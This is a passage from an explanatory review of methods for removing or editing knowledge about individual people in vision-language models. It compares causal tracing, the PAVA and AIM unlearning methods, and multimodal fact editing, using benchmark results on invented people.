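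Causal tracing had shown where the model uses information about a person, and their weight transplant had pointed to the MLPs as the main place where it stores that information. To narrow this down, Ko and colleagues transplanted the MLPs cumulatively, starting from the lowest layer, and measured the gain

$$\Delta(m, N) = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{\text{transplanted}}(m, N) - S_{\text{untrained}}\right]$$

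where $m$ is the type of component, $N$ the highest transplanted layer and $S$ the log-probability of the right answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gain per added layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the layers where MLPs had the strongest effect on picture questions. A layer's gain may depend on the layers already transplanted below it, so these figures don't show how much each layer stores by itself.

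Their third test estimated how much a change would damage vision. For each person, they asked questions that required stored knowledge, such as where the person lives, and questions that the picture alone could answer, such as hair colour. They calculated the Fisher information of every weight for both sets of questions. This is the average squared gradient of the answer's score, and it is high if a small change to the weight would strongly affect the answer. The overlap for a module $M$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of values:

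$$\rho(M) = \cos\left(F_M^{\text{identity}},\ F_M^{\text{visual}}\right)$$

Suppose a module has three weights, with values of 9, 1 and 0 for identity questions and 0, 1 and 9 for visual ones. The overlap is then 1/82, or about 0.01, and a developer could change the first weight with little risk to vision. If the two sets were identical, the overlap would be 1.

Overlap was highest in the vision encoder and the projector, lower in the decoder's attention, and lowest in the decoder's MLPs. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the reasoning behind this test. It reports that, across three unlearning methods, models with less entangled representations lost less of their other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting.

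### Deleting people through the MLPs

Ko and colleagues combined these findings in a method called Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring (PAVA). It trains only the MLPs that tracing had picked out for picture questions and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAA}}$$

The first part is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Liu and colleagues also used:

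$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid I, q)}{p_0(a \mid I, q)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the changed model gives to answer $a$ for image $I$ and question $q$, $p_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Gradient ascent pushes against the answer with the same force however unlikely it has become, which can wreck the model. NPO starts with the same force but reduces it as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the force is 18% of its initial value when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was originally.

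The second part is the visual-attribute anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAA}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(a_{\text{vis}} \mid I, q_{\text{vis}})\right]$$

The method trains the model to keep giving its original answers to questions about hair, clothing and background in the same photographs. For Williams, it would make the answer "Marsha Garces" less likely without making "a man with a beard" less likely, and the training would need no pictures of other people.

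The main experiment deleted knowledge of 25 of 500 invented people. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer to a picture question contained a true fact about the person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | Uses data on other people | Deleted people | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 54.0 | 87.9 |
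| KL minimisation | Yes | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| Neuron pruning (MANU) | Yes | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| NPO on the whole decoder | No | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| PAVA | No | 36.0 | 74.9 |

Among the methods that use no data about other people, PAVA made the model forget the most and did the least damage to its knowledge of those other people. The remaining 36% probably includes some lucky guesses, because the judge accepted any overlap with the truth, such as "software engineer" for a software development manager. Ko and colleagues don't report how often a model that had never seen the profiles would pass this test.

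The results were weaker in other tests. Accuracy on deleted people fell from 72% to 46% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 80% to 62% in Qwen3-VL-8B. When Ko and colleagues deleted 10% of the people from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of 5%, accuracy fell from 89% to 73%. On ReMem, a second benchmark, they deleted one person from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is closer to a real deletion request. Correct answers about that person fell from 93% to 37%, and to 38% with new pictures and rephrased questions. Accuracy on everyone else fell from 100% to 96%.

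After PAVA, 98% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about deleted people were still of the right type, such as a city in reply to a question about residence. Ko and colleagues count this as a success because the model has not collapsed. But most of these answers were wrong, so the model had started to invent facts. Asked who Williams married, it might name a woman he never married. Claude also invented facts when it recognized a name as familiar but lacked the requested fact, and PAVA may similarly remove facts without removing familiarity. Declining to answer would usually be better for the person concerned.

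### Text first, then pictures

Names and photographs have their largest effects in mostly different MLP layers, so Ko and colleagues tried removing knowledge about people separately for each type of input. They first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to forget answers to text questions about certain people, changing either the whole decoder or only the MLPs most important for names, and stopped both versions at the same level of forgetting. Training the whole decoder reduced the share of on-topic text answers about other people from 100% to 88%, while training only the selected MLPs left it at 100%.

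They then trained both versions to forget answers to picture questions. The whole-decoder version still answered 64% of picture questions about deleted people correctly, down from 72%, and its accuracy on text questions about other people fell from 36% to 18%. The version with targeted changes and the visual anchor correctly answered 38% of picture questions about deleted people and 34% of text questions about other people, but its accuracy on picture questions about other people fell from 69% to 59%.

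This is good evidence that developers can change the picture route without much damage to text answers in general. It is weaker evidence about text deletion, because the model had learned little from text before unlearning. On fill-in-the-blank text questions about the people whose facts were to be deleted, it scored 16% before unlearning and 8% afterwards.

The experiment also doesn't show whether PAVA cut the link from a face to the person, weakened the links from the person to the facts, or both, because Ko and colleagues don't report text accuracy for the deleted people after the picture training. From the user's point of view, training on both routes comes closest to removing an identity. But it changes the two routes separately, which would work equally well if the model had no shared identity to remove.

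### Whether locating a fact shows where to change it

Hase and colleagues found that in GPT-J, the tracing result for a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, which is a reason to doubt the whole approach. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and editing success. They also tried related tasks, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing predicted success best when the editing task closely copied the tracing procedure, but even then the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

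The ROME editing method had an average success of over 96% at every layer tested except the last. So a fact can be easy to overwrite at many layers, including layers where tracing finds little. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models often have several sets of layers that can retrieve the same fact.

Ko and colleagues address this objection by training other parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same NPO loss but without the visual anchor. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after this training.

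| Part trained | Deleted people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs with the largest tracing effects | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs with middling effects | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the smallest effects | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Randomly chosen MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, around its largest tracing effect | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Attention had a strong tracing effect at the last position, yet training it lowered accuracy on deleted people by only 10 points. Hase and colleagues were therefore right that a strong tracing effect doesn't identify a good place to edit. Attention appears to move the facts rather than store them, a difference that the transplant experiment could show but tracing couldn't. The comparison is imperfect because the attention layers were also in a different part of the decoder from the chosen MLPs.

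Among the MLPs, tracing did help find a good target. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing one fact shows where to edit that fact, while Ko and colleagues averaged over many people to choose one set of layers for everyone. Ko and colleagues also judged a method partly by how much other knowledge survived, but ROME's success score measures only the edited fact. The collapse after training randomly chosen MLPs is less convincing evidence, because gentler training of those layers might have worked.

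Research on text-only models supports the distinction between storing a fact and moving it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the MLPs that look up a fact rather than the components that later extract it, because a fact that remains in the model's internal state could come out another way.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance where their models would store facts, so they didn't have to infer it. They trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's details, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The leading unlearning methods suppressed the details well but mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could resurface. When given the right location, a simple gradient-based method removed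 the details much more reliably.

Knowing where facts are actually stored therefore helps, at least when they have a specific location. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts about Williams's marriages to a chosen set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues note that tracing methods can't verify their own results about where such facts are stored.

### Changing the vision encoder instead

*AIM* (Anchor Identity Features, then Match; Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes only the vision encoder. The language model stays the same, so its answers to text-only questions can't change. This makes AIM the clearest attempt so far to cut the link from a face to an identity. After AIM, a model should fail to name Williams's spouse when shown his photograph, but still succeed when given his name.

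The method first learns a faint pattern of pixels that, when added to photographs of the people whose information is to be deleted, makes the model answer "I don't know" to identity questions. It then trains the vision encoder to produce the same output for the unaltered photographs as it previously did for the altered ones, so the pattern is no longer needed.

To protect other people, AIM limits changes to weights that matter for their photographs. Each update is

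$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{deleted}}\right)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient for forgetting, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $F$ measures how strongly each weight affects the encoder's output for a set of people. Subtracting the deleted people from the total leaves the importance of each weight for everyone else. In the simplified form that Lee and colleagues use, a weight ten times as important to the others moves about a tenth as far for the same gradient. The developer must calculate $F_{\text{all}}$ while the training pictures are still available, which rules out the method for models released without it.

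Lee and colleagues based AIM on an analysis of the decoder's last-layer states just before the model answers. In models trained on invented people, the states for identity questions clustered by person, so "What is this person's name?" and "Where does this person work?" led to similar states when asked about the same photograph. The states for questions about visible features instead clustered by question, so asking about shirt colour led to similar states whoever was pictured. Agreement between the identity-question clusters and the people pictured was 0.82 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.97 in Qwen3-VL-8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

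An identity node would produce a shared state for all questions about one person. But each person in this benchmark has only one portrait, so the clusters could equally represent pictures. The last layer also prepares the first word of the answer, so the states would be similar if the model has simply learned to begin its answers with the person's name, as in several examples that Lee and colleagues show from ReMem. The clusters were much weaker in the middle layers, where an identity node would be more useful for retrieving facts.

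The clusters also came from fine-tuning, the extra round of training on invented people. Before it, the model had almost no clusters by person, and afterwards it formed them only for pictures it had trained on. Fine-tuning sharpened the division between identity questions and visual ones too. Before fine-tuning, the main direction of variation in the model's states had a similarity of 0.65 to the direction separating the two kinds of question, and afterwards the similarity was 0.99. The separation that AIM relies on may therefore be much less clear for Williams, whom a model encounters throughout its original training.

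On the ReMem test, AIM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the deleted person from 93% to 30%, a little further than PAVA did. But accuracy for other people also fell, from 100% to 77%; with PAVA, it was still 96%. On the larger benchmark, AIM had a modest effect, lowering Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about deleted people from 68.0% to 53.6%, where guessing would score 25%.

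AIM is meant to make the model answer "I don't know", but the changed model tends to answer as if the photograph showed someone else. For a photograph of an invented shift supervisor called Kenji Tanaka, it answered that Akira Kimura works as a café server. In the network, this would mean that the face now activates the wrong identity node, as when the diarists mistook one person for another. A model changed in this way might attach Tom Hanks's name and marriage to Williams's photograph, which would protect Williams but make the model less accurate about both men.

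The same five researchers wrote both studies, yet PAVA leaves the vision encoder unchanged, while AIM changes only the encoder. The overlap test suggests that changing the encoder risks damaging the model's vision, and AIM's second stage is designed to limit that damage. It seems to succeed fairly well, since 82.7% of LLaVA's answers to visual questions about photographs of the deleted people kept their meaning.

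PAVA needs the true answers it should remove, such as the person's address, but no information about other people. AIM needs only photographs, general types of question, and the importance values saved from training. A developer who wants typed questions to work as before has a good reason to choose AIM, but weakening the stored facts requires changing the decoder.

### Changing one fact through every route

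Neither method corrects individual facts. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits of this kind to Qwen3-Omni-30B, which accepts text, speech and images. One edit changed the cyclist Paola Pezzo's citizenship from Italy to Sweden. They trained the model on typed questions with four standard methods, then asked the same questions in all three formats. On average, the edits held for 96.0% of typed questions, 37.5% of spoken questions and 7.4% of questions in images.

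The images contained no faces, only the printed question with the name included. The model only had to read them, so poor recognition of a person can't explain the failure. The training seems to have tied the new answer closely to typed input. The failure also complicates the comparison with Balaji and colleagues, whose models learned to refuse harmful typed requests and then refused the same requests in images. A general habit of refusing may transfer between formats more easily than a new fact about one person.

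The remedy was to train on each question as text, speech and a printed image, always with the same new answer. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m} \exp\left(\frac{L_m}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

where $L_m$ is the loss for format $m$ and $\tau$ controls how much attention the training gives to the format with the highest loss. If the losses are 1 for text, 1 for speech and 3 for images, and $\tau$ is 1, images receive about 79% of the weight. Kulshreshtha and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, which increased the emphasis on the weakest format.

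After this training, more than 99% of edits held in every format. The training changed which inputs the language model learned to connect with the new answer, without adding facts or changing the encoders. Deleting facts was harder. For questions in images, a score for how closely the model resembled one that had never learned the facts rose only from about 2 to 11 out of 100.

In the network, changing the link between Pezzo's identity node and "Italian" should change the answer whatever format the question takes, so the 7.4% is hard to reconcile with it. The remedy isn't evidence for that prediction, because a model could learn the new answer separately for each format.

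To correct a model's record of Williams's spouse, a developer could add photographs of Williams as another format, but Kulshreshtha and colleagues didn't test this. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) found a similar problem in models that produce images, where only about an eighth to a quarter of the success of text edits carried over to the images.

### Suppression and removal

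Ko and colleagues tested whether the deleted information could return. They retrained each unlearned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10%, 20% or 30% of the deleted people, then asked it about the others. If the facts about the others were still in the model, this training might bring them back. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points after PAVA, 8.7 after NPO on the whole decoder and 19.7 after gradient ascent.

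This suggests that PAVA does more than hide the answers, but it doesn't prove that the facts are gone. ReMem includes an exposure score, which measures how much of the information remains in the model's answer probabilities even when its answers no longer reveal it. PAVA lowered the score only from 0.57 to 0.53, and AIM had nearly the same effect. Lee and colleagues' own robustness test raises a similar doubt. AIM had lowered LLaVA's score for reproducing the facts about deleted people from 60.2 to 49.5, but blurring the photographs raised it to 54.2.

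Both studies used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run. The people were invented, with one tidy profile each, and the models learned about them in one extra round of training. By contrast, a model may have read about Williams in thousands of documents and seen him at many ages. Ko and colleagues expect such knowledge to be less sharply localized. Without a copy of the model from before it encountered Williams, researchers also couldn't check what a successful deletion should look like.

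### What the stages add to tracing

Ko and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to change, but it can't determine which answers a deletion request should affect. PAVA's 36% on picture questions could result from a lost face link, a lost identity or lost facts. The stage models predict a different pattern of loss in each case, so typed questions and a test of familiarity could help distinguish them.

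Some of these distinctions don't require psychology. Zhang and colleagues separated recognising an entity from knowing facts about it by analysing models' errors. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise tests whether a model that has learned to recognise a cultural concept in images can describe its appearance without an image and recall facts about it from one. The psychological models also separate a person's name from their identity, and familiarity from both. The familiarity test matters most in practice, because a model that still treats Williams as known is more likely to make up a spouse for him than to answer "I don't know".
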